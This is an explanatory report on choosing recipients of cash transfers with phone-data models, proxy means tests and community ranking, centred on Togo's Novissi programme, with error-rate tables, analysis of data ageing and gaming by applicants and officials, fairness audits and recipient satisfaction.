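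There are still good reasons to use the list. Consumption would have been a poor standard for a programme meant to help families with no earning man or with children at work, and the Afghan officials had checked each selected household in person. If the aim is to extend a trusted but slow procedure to more villages, agreement with that procedure is the right thing to measure. The phone model missed 58% of the chosen households, so by that standard it was a weak substitute for the visits.

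The list cannot show how many poor people the programme itself left out. In the Balkh villages, 62% of households not classified as ultra-poor were below the national poverty line.

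## Togo's Novissi programme: every step at which poor people dropped out

Researchers only simulated selection by phone data in Afghanistan, but Togo's government used a phone model to decide whom to pay, and recorded how many people applied, managed to register and received money. Most poor people in the programme's area lost their chance of a payment before the model ranked anyone. Novissi remains a showcase for the government. Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, spoke about the country's digital projects at an AI summit in Seoul in October 2026, and Icilome's *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud* (2026), an article on a Togolese news site, called the praise for Novissi there ridiculous.

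### How the rural programme chose people

Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewe) began on 8 April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. Its first stage paid about 510,000 informal workers, mostly in and around the capital, Lomé. That autumn the government and GiveDirectly extended it to the rural poor. Togo had no social registry and no time to build one during the pandemic, so they used satellite images to choose places and phone records to choose people.

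The satellite estimates came from a model that Joshua Blumenstock, one of the Novissi researchers, and three colleagues had trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries. The estimates, averaged over each canton's population, had a correlation of 0.57 with canton-level consumption in Togo's national survey. Poor people who had registered to vote outside the 100 cantons with the lowest estimates could not qualify at first, although later phases covered 200 cantons. The rural error rates below leave these people out.

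Within the 100 cantons, people qualified if the phone model estimated their consumption at less than $1.25 a day. This group was the poorest 29% of subscribers. The survey used to train the model was only weeks old, which helped because the model was less accurate in tests with data about 18 months out of date.

Applicants dialled a free code from any basic phone, gave their voter card number and answered five short questions. The phone companies paid successful applicants by mobile money and opened accounts for those who had none. Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months. In its first three months the programme received 181,028 registrations and accepted 49,083 people (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*). The researchers were running a randomised trial of the payments' effects, so 21,410 of those accepted were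 not paid until June 2021. By August 2021 the programme had paid 138,589 people.

The 29% quota was a share of registrants and would have been much smaller as a share of residents. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* reports that the initial funding could cover roughly 57,000 of the 580,000 citizens in the 100 cantons, or one in ten. The poorest 29% of those citizens would number about 168,000, so even perfect selection would have left out two-thirds of them until more money arrived. The researchers' tests assume a place for everyone in the poorest 29%, so they measure how well each method ranks people but don't account for this shortage.

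### Error rates in two tests

Aiken and colleagues tested the model in two settings. The rural test used the 8,915 phone users from the September 2020 survey, most of them in the 100 cantons, and counted the 29% with the lowest PMT scores as poor. The national test simulated a countrywide programme using the 4,171 households in the 2018–2019 survey that had usable phone records, and counted the 29% with the lowest consumption as poor.

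| Method | Exclusion error, rural test | Exclusion error, national test |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal occupations, as in Novissi's first stage | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation first | 59% | 48% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question scorecard | no data | 40% |
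| PMT | no data | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

Togo's cantons are grouped into 40 larger districts called prefectures. In the rural test, the phone model did better than any other method Togo could have used in 2020. The machine learning mattered, because choosing the people who spent least on their phones did little better than a lottery.

Novissi's original rule did worse than a lottery in both tests. The informal workers it favoured were usually better off than farmers. The average farming household consumed $1.53 per person per day, compared with $2.75 for households headed by merchants and service workers. The rule made some sense for its original purpose of helping people in the capital whose work the lockdown had stopped.

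Paying farmers first would have missed slightly fewer poor households nationally than the phone model did, and it needs only the occupation people gave when they registered to vote. Aiken and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit on how well occupational rules could perform, because they used the same consumption survey to rank the occupations and to test the rule. The government never considered paying farmers first. The result is still awkward for phone-based targeting, because a simple rule did about as well nationally as a model that used a thousand phone features.

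The study's abstract states that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with the geographic options, and increased them by 9–35% compared with methods that need a social registry. Readers can easily take these for percentage points, but they are relative changes between the rates in the table:

against cantons, rural test: (67 − 53) ÷ 67 = 21% lower

against cantons, national test: (52 − 50) ÷ 52 = 4% lower

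against the asset index, national test: (50 − 46) ÷ 46 = 9% higher

against the PMT, national test: (50 − 37) ÷ 37 = 35% higher

Out of every 100 poor people, the phone model reached 14 more than canton targeting in the rural test and 2 more in the national one. The second difference is too small to be reliable, because each rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The 21% reduction in exclusion errors also depends on which geographic method the model is compared with. Pritadrajati quotes the same comparison with canton targeting, recall of 47% against 33%, but targeting whole prefectures worked better in rural areas. The phone model's advantage over prefecture targeting was 8 points, a 13% relative reduction in exclusion errors. GiveDirectly, describing an earlier draft of the study, gave a range of 8–14%.

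The 37% figure for the proxy means test is a best case too. The researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, so it had no time to go out of date. Togo would also have needed a registry of every household before it could use such a test.

### Checks on the rural result

In the rural test, the researchers used PMT scores both to train the phone model and to evaluate it, so the 53% is the share of people in the PMT's poorest 29% whom the model left out.

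The PMT used the household's prefecture as an input, and a phone model can largely work out the prefecture from the towers that carry the calls. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021) lists the ten features that the rural model used most, eight of which are counts or shares of calls made in a particular prefecture. The top three include the shares of calls made in Doufelgou and in Cinkassé. The PMT gives Doufelgou the lowest weight of any prefecture and Cinkassé the highest, so the phone model had apparently learned part of the formula it was being tested against.

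Location accounts for most, but not all, of the model's accuracy. A phone model that used only location features had a correlation of 0.35 with the PMT, compared with 0.41 for the full model. In the national test, where consumption was the standard, the correlations were 0.42 for the location-only model and 0.46 for the full model. Ranking people only by the poverty of the prefecture where their phone was usually active missed 64% of the rural poor, 11 percentage points more than the full model. Phone records therefore helped separate richer from poorer people within a prefecture, though less than a comparison with a lottery suggests.

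The PMT also does not detect the kind of hardship Novissi was meant to relieve. It depends on schooling, the number of children, and possessions such as a stove or a fridge, none of which changes in the month when a market closes. Phone data did not make up for this. Aiken and colleagues later found that models trained on phone records were much worse at predicting food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic status than at predicting PMT scores. Nobody knows how many of the people the model rejected had been made poor by the lockdown.

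The most useful check repeats the national test on its 2,306 rural households, using consumption to measure poverty. The phone model missed 57% of the poor, compared with 63% for prefecture targeting, 64% for canton targeting and 71% for a lottery. Its 7-point lead over canton targeting was half the lead in the headline comparison. The asset index missed 56% and the PMT 46%, but the phone model was still the best method available to Togo at the time. These households came from the whole countryside, where living standards vary more than in the 100 poorest cantons. The result therefore supports the phone model's advantage over geographic targeting but doesn't confirm its exact size.

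The same researchers also replaced the national PMT with one fitted only to rural households. The phone model's exclusion error hardly changed, at 54%, while the asset index's fell from 70% to 54%. The asset index therefore did poorly in the main rural test mostly because of the PMT used to define poverty, so that test is not evidence that phone records identify poor households better than asset lists do in villages.

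The results also change when exclusion is measured against a poverty line. About 76% of the people in the rural survey had PMT scores below $1.90 a day, so a programme with places for 29% had to miss at least 62% of them. The phone model and choosing whole prefectures each missed 66%, and a lottery missed 71%. Where most people are poor, the phone model is useful mainly for finding the very poorest, and it adds little for a government that only wants its payments to reach people below the poverty line.

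Both tests leave out people without phone records. This hardly affects the comparison between methods, because Novissi paid everyone by mobile money and no ranking method could have got aid to anyone without phone access. But it does overstate recall. Counting the third of households in the national survey that had no usable records would lower the phone model's recall from 50% to about 34% or less, if the number of places stayed the same.

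These error rates come from simulations using surveys conducted before the payments. The researchers had hoped to interview people afterwards to see who had been left out, but the pandemic prevented it.

### Losses before the model ranked anyone

A poor person had to pass several other hurdles to receive money. Aiken and colleagues used surveys and programme records to estimate how many people passed each one.

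| Hurdle | Share who passed | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Having a voter card | 83–98% | All adults |
| Owning a phone | 50% | Rural adults |
| Having used the SIM card recently | 72–97% | People who registered |
| Trying to register | 35–46% | Voters in the 100 cantons |
| Completing registration | 72% | People who tried |
| Being selected by the model | 47% | Poorest 29% of phone users |

Voter card coverage is given as a range because 3.63 million people had registered to vote, but estimates of Togo's adult population run from 3.7 to 4.4 million. The card also determined which canton a person was counted in. When interviewers asked people where they lived, only 70% named the canton on their card. Some had probably moved, while others knew the name of their village but not their canton. A poor farmer whose card showed an address outside the 100 cantons could not qualify, even if he now lived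 in one of them.

Phone ownership was a much bigger barrier. Summaries of the study, including Pritadrajati's and J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, often mention only that 15% of Togolese households had no phone. In rural areas, where the programme operated, 23% of households had no phone, and half of adults had none of their own. These numbers date from 2018–2019, and ownership had probably risen by the time of the payments.

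Novissi tried to lower this hurdle by letting several people register on one handset, provided each had a SIM card. But the model could score a SIM only if somebody had used it to call or text between March and September 2020. Of the SIMs registered in November and December, 27% had no such record. Some people had probably bought a SIM to apply, and others may have used the spare second card in a family phone. A woman who put a new SIM into her husband's phone could complete the form correctly and still receive no payment because the model could not score her.

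Phone sharing also makes existing poverty scores less accurate, because the model produces one estimate for everyone who regularly uses the same phone. When interviewers phoned registered people in May 2021, 17% of respondents were not the person who had registered.

The largest loss in the programme's records was among people who never tried to register. Radio stations, community leaders and field teams publicised the programme, and 245,454 subscribers tried to join. About 87% of them came from the eligible cantons, which had 528,562 registered voters, so around 40% of voters there tried. Aiken and colleagues call this step "programme awareness", but the records don't show whether the others had never heard of Novissi, had no phone, expected a refusal or distrusted the offer.

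Of those who tried to register, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The form had only five questions but required some reading. *G2Px in Togo*, a World Bank case study by Webster, Boko and Akogbeto that deals mainly with the urban stage, puts the national literacy rate at 64%. Most of the six informal workers in its focus group in Lomé had needed help to register. Six people are too few to estimate a rate, but if city traders struggled with the menu, farmers with less schooling probably did too.

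### How many poor people got through

Multiplying the last three rates gives a rough idea of the combined loss:

0.404 tried × 0.72 registered × 0.47 selected = 0.137

By this estimate, about 14 in every 100 poor voters in the 100 cantons got through every step, so the exclusion error was 86%, compared with 53% for the model alone. Multiplying by phone ownership too would count people without phones twice, because the 40% who tried is a share of all voters and already counts people without phones as not having tried.

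The calculation assumes that the hurdles are independent, meaning that poor people try to register and succeed as often as everyone else, and that the model is as accurate among people who register as among those who don't. The researchers could test this by following the respondents of the September 2020 survey through each stage. The table gives the number remaining out of every 100.

| Stage | All phone users surveyed | Poorest 29% of them |
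|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 100 | 100 |
| Had a voter card | 100 | 100 |
| Tried to register | 45 | 60 |
| Completed registration | 35 | 47 |
| Selected by the model | 16 | 29 |

Among the poorest phone users, 29% got through every step, twice the rough estimate. Almost all of them had voter cards, so requiring a card excluded few people who had a phone. The poorest were also more likely to apply than other phone users, which fits the theory of self-selection. The model correctly identified 61% of the poor who had registered, compared with 47% of the poor in the whole survey.

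Aiken and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher recall. The poor people who apply may also be the ones with low phone scores, or the model may be better at recognising poverty among people who know about such programmes. The programme's publicity may also have contributed, because it texted people whom the model had already scored as poor, urging them to register. Poor people whom the model had misjudged would not have received these messages. There is only limited evidence for this effect. Judging by the records, about 35% of people with low phone scores tried to register, no more than among voters in general.

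Recall rose partly because people who completed registration had lower scores than phone users in general, so the simulation selected a larger share of them, 47%. A lottery that selected 47% of registered people would have selected 47% of the poor people among them. The model's advantage over a lottery was therefore 14 points among registered people, compared with 18 points in the full survey.

Based on the survey, of every 100 poor phone users, about 40 never tried to register, 13 tried and failed, and the model rejected 19 who had registered. A perfect model would have raised the number selected from 29 to 47. Getting more people to register would have let the model consider more poor people, but without more money it would also have increased competition for each place. The whole process missed 71% of poor phone users, whereas a lottery that paid 16% of phone users, as this simulated programme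 did, would have missed 84%.

These figures describe only people with working phones. If poor rural adults owned phones as often as rural adults in general, 29 in 100 phone users corresponds to about 14 in 100 poor adults. If everyone in a household with a phone could use it, the figure rises to 22. Both figures are probably too high because poor people are less likely to have phones, although growth in phone ownership after 2019 would raise them. With either figure, the model's 53% exclusion error greatly understates how many of the rural poor went without aid.

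### The fairness audit and the people it left out

Aiken and colleagues also checked whether the model treated some groups worse than others. They compared people by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children, using two measures. The first, demographic parity, compares the share of a group that the method selects with the share of the group that is poor. With the letters from the four-way table of selected and missed households, and N for the size of the group:

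(A + C) ÷ N − (A + B) ÷ N = (C − B) ÷ N

A positive result means the group receives more places than it has poor members, and a negative one means it receives fewer. The second measure is each household's predicted rank minus its true rank, divided by the total number of households. If the results for a group are mostly positive, the method tends to rank its members as richer than they are.

The audit found that the phone model did not systematically rank women as richer than they were or create significant exclusion errors for any ethnic group, religion or age group. Accuracy differed slightly between groups, and no method achieved perfect parity. Geographic targeting produced the largest gaps, which is unsurprising because ethnic groups in Togo tend to live in particular regions.

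Parity can hide errors, however, because a non-poor household that the programme pays offsets a poor one that it misses. Suppose that 30 of 100 households headed by widows are poor. A method that selects 30 of the 100, but only 10 of the poor ones, has a parity gap of zero and an exclusion error of 67%. Comparing exclusion errors between groups is a more direct test, and the survey that followed people through registration allows a rough comparison by sex. Women made up 19% of the poor people who completed registration and 17% of those whom the model then selected, which implies that it selected about 54% of the poor women who registered and 62% of the poor men. The gap is based on rounded percentages and a small number of women, so it may be due to chance, but it is a reason to repeat the audit on the people who applied.

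The main audit used the national survey because the rural survey had not recorded all the characteristics. It compared heads of household rather than individual applicants, and included only those with phone records. It could not detect unfairness towards households that gave no phone number, because they were left out. Women headed 45% of these households, compared with 23% of those in the audit, and the average head was nine years older.

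For women, phone ownership mattered far more than any bias in the model. In rural areas 33% of women and 71% of men had a phone. If the programme selected 29 of every 100 poor phone owners, whether men or women, it would reach about 10 of every 100 poor rural women and 21 of every 100 poor rural men, even with a model that passed every fairness test. Sharing phones would narrow that gap but leave women dependent on the owner. Lawson acknowledged the problem in GovInsider's *How Togo is using mobile and satellite data to reach the vulnerable*, saying that men typically own the household's phone and that this "deprives women of independent access" to services. Novissi paid women more than men, but this helped only the women who completed the earlier steps.

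In the first, urban stage, applicants needed a voter card showing an eligible occupation and place, and access to a phone. They did not need a history of phone use, so a new SIM in a borrowed handset met the phone requirement. Women made up 65% of recipients, but the lack of a phone-history rule cannot explain the whole figure, because the eligible occupations included their work as traders and tailors. Webster and colleagues recommend letting people register in person and collect payments over the counter where necessary. Aiken and colleagues call for manual enrolment and a way to appeal. Either would give people without phones a chance of receiving aid, but a programme that ranks applicants by phone score would still need another way to judge how poor they are.

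## How accuracy changes after launch: ageing data and gaming

The error rates reported so far mostly describe newly fitted formulas and phone-data models, but a programme may use the same scores for years. Over that time, families' circumstances change, and applicants and officials learn what lowers a score. Either can lead the programme to exclude poor households even if the model stays the same.

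### Old answers and old formulas

A PMT can go out of date because the answers in the registry are old. After the interview, a child may be born, a son may leave for the city, or the family may sell its motorbike. The formula also goes out of date, because the relationship between a household's answers and its consumption changes. Owning a mobile phone may have been a sign of comfort in 2008 but meant little ten years later. Updating the formula takes only a new sample survey of consumption, which is much cheaper than interviewing every registered household again to update the answers.

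Household survey data go out of date quickly. In Rwanda, at least one registry fact changed for 99.9% of households within four years, and household size changed for 87%, according to research cited in *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023). *Moving targets* also measures how much accuracy a proxy means test (PMT) loses as it ages. The published one-page summary covers four African countries, and a longer preliminary draft covers six countries, including Peru.

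The draft uses surveys that returned to the same households three to five times between 2008 and 2019. To simulate an out-of-date programme, the researchers fitted a PMT to one survey round, scored held-out households on their answers from that round, and compared the scores with the same households' consumption in a later round. With fresh data and a 30% quota, the average exclusion error was 37%. It rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update, which would bring it to 45–46% after five years. The published summary reports the same yearly rise but starts from 42.4%.

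The researchers also mixed old answers with new formulas and the reverse. For a quota of 30%, with ages in years and the result in percentage points, they estimated:

rise in exclusion error = 1.85 × age of answers + 0.65 × age of formula − 0.15 × age of answers × age of formula

The table applies this equation to a programme that launched five years ago.

| What the government refreshes | Age of answers | Age of formula | Rise in exclusion error |
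|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 5 years | 8.8 points |
| Formula only | 5 years | new | 9.3 points |
| Answers only | new | 5 years | 3.3 points |
| Both | new | new | 0 |

A government that pays for a new consumption survey to update its formula but keeps its old registry is unlikely to find more of the poor. Accuracy may even fall slightly, because the new formula reflects how owning a phone or having a tin roof relates to poverty today, while the registry records who had them five years ago.

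Because of the last term in the equation, errors grow more slowly once both parts are old. After eight years the equation gives a rise of 10.4 points, compared with 13.6 if errors rose by a steady 1.7 points a year. The difference matters because updates are often late. The draft cites typical gaps of five to eight years between updates, although Guven and colleagues' average for survey-based registries was 3.7 years.

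The yearly loss of accuracy ranged from 0.8 points in Tanzania, where the sample had only 424 households, to 3.9 in Uganda. The true loss is probably larger, because the researchers kept only households that appeared in every round. A couple who married and set up home after the last registration drive, for example, would be missing from the registry.

The Bangladesh study by Aiken and colleagues cites *Moving targets* for a much higher figure, a fall in targeting accuracy of 9 percentage points a year. The draft's introduction gives 9 points as the loss in the share of variation in consumption that the PMT explains, but its results put that loss at 6 points. Neither number measures a rise in exclusion error. If exclusion error did rise by 9 points a year, a PMT that started by missing 37% of the poor would miss 82% after five years, which is worse than a lottery.

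As the data aged, exclusion errors rose slightly faster with gradient boosting than with the usual stepwise regression, by 1.9 percentage points a year instead of 1.7. Gradient boosting started with a lower exclusion error, 34.8% against 37.0%, and at those rates its lead would last about nine years. A flexible model can therefore keep a small advantage between updates, but it needs updating just as much.

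### Lasting and temporary poverty

*How can governments target social policies to those most in need* (Teschke, 2025) uses household surveys from eight countries and reaches a more reassuring conclusion, that a PMT's performance stays "remarkably stable over time". Its conclusion differs from that of *Moving targets* mainly because the two papers define differently whom the programme should reach. *Moving targets* counts a household as poor if its consumption is low in the later year. Teschke argues that consumption in any one year partly reflects bad luck and survey mistakes, so even a perfect list of this year's poor will contain many errors by the next survey. A PMT relies on facts that change slowly, and it does well at including households that are poor year after year and excluding those that never are.

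Even a perfectly accurate list of poor households can go out of date within a year. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) followed households in the district of Nouna, Burkina Faso, from 2007 to 2009 and counted the poorest 30% in each year as poor. Of the households that were poor in 2007, 53% were not poor in 2008. A programme that had selected exactly the right households in 2007 and kept the same list would therefore have had an exclusion error of 53% a year later. Only 11% of rural households and 4% of urban ones were poor in all three years.

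The right standard depends on the programme. One that supports families through years of deprivation can reasonably overlook a single bad season, and Teschke recommends PMTs for that purpose and disaster relief or insurance for sudden losses. An emergency scheme like Novissi exists to help people who have just lost their income. Teschke also finds that updating only the formula or only the household data brings limited improvement. This conflicts with *Moving targets*, where updating the household data alone removed more than half of the added errors.

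Household data that change slowly are a weak basis for choosing aid recipients in a crisis. *Shooting a Moving Target* (Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing recipients in Colombia before, during and after the 2020 economic crisis. Updating the PMT data did not improve social welfare. Raising the eligibility threshold did, because it reduced exclusion errors, though it also let in more households that were not poor. Adding data on household shocks also reduced exclusion errors, with a smaller expansion of the programme. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Can Dynamic Targeting Mechanisms Improve the Social Value of Safety Nets* reports a 12% welfare gain from such an approach.

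Interviewing households again does little to update their scores in a crisis because, according to a World Bank blog post on national poverty estimates, housing, schooling and assets barely change when welfare drops suddenly. A family whose father has been ill all year would get almost the same score from a second interview as from the first.

### Do neighbours see further ahead?

If neighbours know who is likely to become poorer, their rankings might stay accurate for longer than a formula's. Hillebrecht and colleagues tested this using a real selection of households for aid in Nouna in 2007. At community meetings, residents discussed what makes a household poor and elected three informants, who separately ranked the households. The poorest 30% received vouchers for half-price health insurance. The vouchers were worth only about $1.20 per person a year to those who used them, so they were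 unlikely to affect consumption. The researchers compared the informants' rankings with a simulated PMT that used 15 facts about each household.

In 2007 the proxy means test (PMT) made fewer errors than community ranking. In the 2020 working paper, the PMT's error rate a year later was 12% higher than the community's when the poorest 30% counted as poor, though that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.104). By late 2009 the two methods had similar error rates overall, and in the villages neither did much better than a lottery. The published article, *The dynamics of poverty targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2023), reports more cautiously that the PMT was more accurate at first and that the methods performed equally well 12 and 30 months later. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the PMT lost its initial advantage, but not that community ranking became more accurate than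 the PMT.

Some of the PMT's lead in 2007 may have come from overfitting, because the researchers fitted it to 2007 consumption and tested it on many of the same households. A held-out test would probably have shown a smaller advantage in 2007 and a smaller loss afterwards.

Still, the communities seemed to have information that helped predict future poverty. Adding their choices to 26 recorded household facts improved predictions of poverty in 2008 by 25%, but did not improve predictions for 2007. The communities also took account of movable possessions that a typical PMT leaves out. They were no better than the PMT at finding households that were poor in all three years, so skill at spotting lasting poverty does not explain the better predictions for 2008.

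### How phone models age

Models that use phone data also become less accurate as they age, even though an operator's logs are always current and scoring everyone again costs little. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that precision fell by 10–14% when either the model or the phone data were about 18 months old. If these are relative changes, like the study's other percentages, the 50% recall in the national test would fall to between 43% and 45%. Choosing the poorest cantons achieved 48%, so an 18-month-old phone model could do worse than geographic targeting. The phone model had a larger lead in the rural programme, where the same loss would leave it slightly ahead of the best geographic option.

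A test in Haiti suggests that retraining may not always restore a model's accuracy. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, matched 505 people's phone records to surveys from 2018 and April 2021. Predictions from a model trained on the 2018 data had a correlation of 0.44 with wealth in 2018 and 0.37 with wealth in 2021. According to the abstract, the old model did 15–30% worse than one trained on the new data. But in the paper's results, the newly trained model did even worse, with a correlation of 0.32, and the 15–30% matches the old model's decline from its own 2018 performance. With 505 people, differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

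One possible reason is that phone records had become less informative. As people moved to apps such as WhatsApp, fewer of their calls and texts appeared in the operator's logs, and the pandemic changed when and where they used their phones. The 2018 model relied most on how many towers a person's phone used on weekdays and how much credit they bought, and the later one relied most on mobile data. Poorer and less educated people were less likely to remain in the sample, and earlier work found that better-off people keep the same number for longer. A phone-based programme could lose track of poor people because they change numbers.

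Frequent scoring is useful only if scores change when people's circumstances do, and evidence from Novissi's randomised trial is discouraging. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, the 2023 paper on that trial, reports that people who had received five months of payments had better food security, better mental health and a better view of their own economic position in interviews than people who were still waiting. Welfare estimates from phone records did not show similar gains. The researchers think it is hard to detect short-term changes from phone data among rural people who are all fairly poor. Such estimates are therefore also unlikely to detect a sudden loss, such as a failed harvest.

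The *Moving targets* draft suggests that a new phone model could be preferable to a proxy means test (PMT) that is six or more years old, assuming the PMT leads by 10 points when both are new. In Togo's national test the PMT led by 13 points. At a steady loss of 1.7 points a year, it would take nearly eight years to lose that lead. In the draft's other equation, errors level off, so the PMT never loses more than about 10 points and the phone model never catches up. An old PMT may therefore still be the better choice where one exists, at least for finding lasting poverty.

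### How gaming takes places from the poor

Gaming means changing one's answers or behaviour to get a better score without becoming poorer. Its effect on poor people depends on whether the programme has a quota. Take the earlier example of 1,000 households, 210 of them poor, where a PMT fills 210 places with 109 poor households and 101 others. Suppose 40 better-off households just above the cutoff hide a fridge or a motorbike, and their scores fall below it.

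| Situation | Households paid | Poor households paid | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hides anything | 210 | 109 | 48% | 48% |
| 40 households hide assets, fixed quota | 210 | 89 | 58% | 58% |
| 40 households hide assets, fixed cutoff | 250 | 109 | 48% | 56% |

Under the quota, the 40 newcomers push out the 40 selected households with the highest scores, and the example assumes that 20 of these are poor. Under a fixed cutoff, nobody loses a place, but spending rises by 19%. Gaming would do no harm under a quota if everyone's score fell equally, because the ranking would stay the same. It does harm because households differ in whether they know what to hide and whether they are willing to lie. Honest households near the cutoff lose out, while the very poorest are safer because their scores are far below it.

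*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) documents the best-known case of scores collecting on one side of a cutoff, in the poverty scores that decided who qualified for social programmes in Colombia. Real living standards vary smoothly, so there should be about as many households just above the cutoff as just below it. Once local officials received the formula, far more households abruptly began to appear on the eligible side. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which points to officials trading eligibility for votes more than to families hiding possessions. Checking applicants' answers would not stop this manipulation if the people doing the checking benefit from it.

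A nationwide experiment in Indonesia tested whether families respond to targeting questions, and whether they change what they own or only what they report. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and phone SIM cards to its targeting census, which covered 25 million households. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports that six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions in a separate survey. The difference then faded. Television sales and actual SIM card ownership did not change.

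The result is reassuring about waste, since families did not give up useful things to look poor. But under-reporting can still make the ranking less accurate, because it moves a household down. The under-reporting was temporary, and a government can limit it by asking about things an interviewer can see, such as the walls.

Community selection can be manipulated too. In Niger, some committee members favoured their own households. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, propose correcting for such favouritism by fitting a formula to community rankings, estimating how much a connection to local leaders improves a household's rank, and removing that influence from the final scores.

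### A model that expects people to respond

Phone use is harder to check than a household's roof, and people can change it. The Togo researchers warned that ranking people by what they spend on calls and texts could invite gaming if a programme used the rule repeatedly, since anyone can work out that spending less helps them qualify. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya that paid participants according to how they used their phones. The researchers measured how hard it was for people to change particular habits, then built a model that took this into account.

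A version with one habit shows the idea. Suppose a rule pays w for each unit of some behaviour, and shifting that behaviour by d units costs a person (c ÷ 2) × d² in inconvenience, where c is higher for habits that are harder to change. The person gains most by choosing:

d = w ÷ c

Suppose a rule gives a behaviour weight w, and c measures how hard that behaviour is to change. If w is 2 and c is 1, the person shifts the behaviour by 2 units. If c is 10, the shift is only 0.2. Ordinary machine learning ignores c and gives a large weight to whatever best predicted poverty when nobody was trying to influence the result, even if that habit is easy to fake. Once people know the rule, easily faked habits mostly show who changed them. The Kenyan method estimates the likely shifts in advance and chooses the weights that will predict best after people respond, which generally means giving more weight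 to habits that are hard to change.

When participants knew the rules, this model made better decisions than one fitted in the usual way, but it is somewhat less accurate if nobody tries to game it. An aid agency would also need to measure how hard it is for its own applicants to change the behaviour the model relies on. People might put up with far more inconvenience for months of cash transfers than for the payments in an experiment, and a poor trader who makes fewer calls to customers in order to qualify could lose business.

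### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

The simplest defence against gaming is to keep the formula secret. Aiken and colleagues note in the Bangladesh study that a "black box" model may be harder to game, but that recipients may prefer transparent rules and that regulations may require them. The European Union's data protection law, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

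Evidence from Colombia and Indonesia suggests that keeping the scoring formula secret protects less than it seems to. In Colombia, the gaming started with local officials, and a national programme can hardly hide the formula from them if they run the interviews. In Indonesia, adding a question to the form was enough to change some families' answers, and they did not need to know its weight. The formula is harder to work out when a model uses phone data, because nobody asks applicants anything. But people still tell each other who was paid, and if the programme runs for years, they have time to guess how it chooses.

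Secrecy also causes exclusion errors. A family refused because of a false match with a stranger's car can correct the mistake only if someone tells them the reason. Follett and Henderson add that researchers have linked PMTs to social unrest, partly because people cannot see how the formula works.

A reasonable compromise is to show every household the facts the programme holds about it, explain which ones counted most against it, and let it correct errors with evidence, without publishing every weight in the formula. This would still reveal something about how the formula works, but mostly about facts that an official can verify. It is much harder to do with a model that uses a thousand phone features, because a refused applicant can't dispute a reason like "your weekday calls used too many towers". In Togo, many of the most important features recorded where people made their calls. Location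 is easier to explain and harder to fake, but a poor person in a richer district can do little about it.

The case for keeping the eligibility rule secret is strongest for a single emergency payment, when nobody has time to learn the rule and an appeal might come too late to matter. It weakens with each additional round of payments, as more people work out the rule or live with uncorrected mistakes.

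### Staying out of formal work

People can also respond by changing how they earn a living. Pritadrajati cites a review of seven randomised trials in six countries that found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage adults from working, but a move away from registered jobs may not show up in total employment. Indonesia gave temporary cash payments in 2005, 2008 and 2013 to make up for cuts in fuel subsidies. Pritadrajati's study found that in the first year after the later rounds, employment fell by about 2% relative to its average and formal employment by about 8%. Recipients were less likely to move into formal jobs, but not significantly more likely to leave the ones they had.

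The payments did not shrink as earnings rose, so recipients had no immediate reason to avoid formal work. Pritadrajati argues that families near the cutoff feared losing future aid, because later rounds ranked households partly by occupation and employment status. This is an inference about motives, and recipients may not have known how the ranking worked. The link is more direct in Uruguay, where formal employment fell under a programme that explicitly tied eligibility to registered earnings.

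Exclusion errors do not capture this harm. A woman who turns down a registered job to protect her family's place on the list has a low income, so the programme counts her as correctly selected, even though she may be poorer than she would have been without the rule.

Nobody knows whether machine learning would make people more or less likely to turn down work to keep their aid. If they cannot tell what the model rewards, they have less reason to refuse a particular job, but they may also become more cautious and avoid anything that might leave a record. More frequent reassessment would make the dilemma worse. Using current employment and income records is one of the best ways to keep a registry up to date, but it also means that a family could lose its aid within months of starting a new job instead of years.

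## What recipients think of selection by algorithm

Keeping a formula secret may reduce gaming, but it also means people must accept a decision they cannot check. Researchers call this acceptance "legitimacy" and most often measure it by asking people whether they are satisfied with the selection process and whether they think it is fair. Some ask people to name households that should be added to the list or removed from it. Others check whether people understand the rule, or whether they agreed to the use of their data.

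One person can give different answers to these questions. The grandmother in the invented family might be pleased with a payment and have no idea why the programme chose her household. She might then object when she learns that the choice depended on the family's phone records.

### The Bangladesh survey

In October 2024, Aiken and colleagues interviewed 1,100 households in the 180 neighbourhoods of Cox's Bazar where the phone model had allocated one set of payments and CBT another. They planned to interview four households in each neighbourhood, one that had received only the phone-based payment, one that had received only the CBT payment, and two that had received neither. That would total only 720 households, so they must have interviewed more than four in many neighbourhoods. They weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling.

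| | Phone-based targeting | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered the programme | 75% | 88% |
| Knew someone who received money | 64% | 69% |
| Satisfied or very satisfied with how it chose recipients | 32% | 58% |
| Thought the selection was fair | 45% | 79% |

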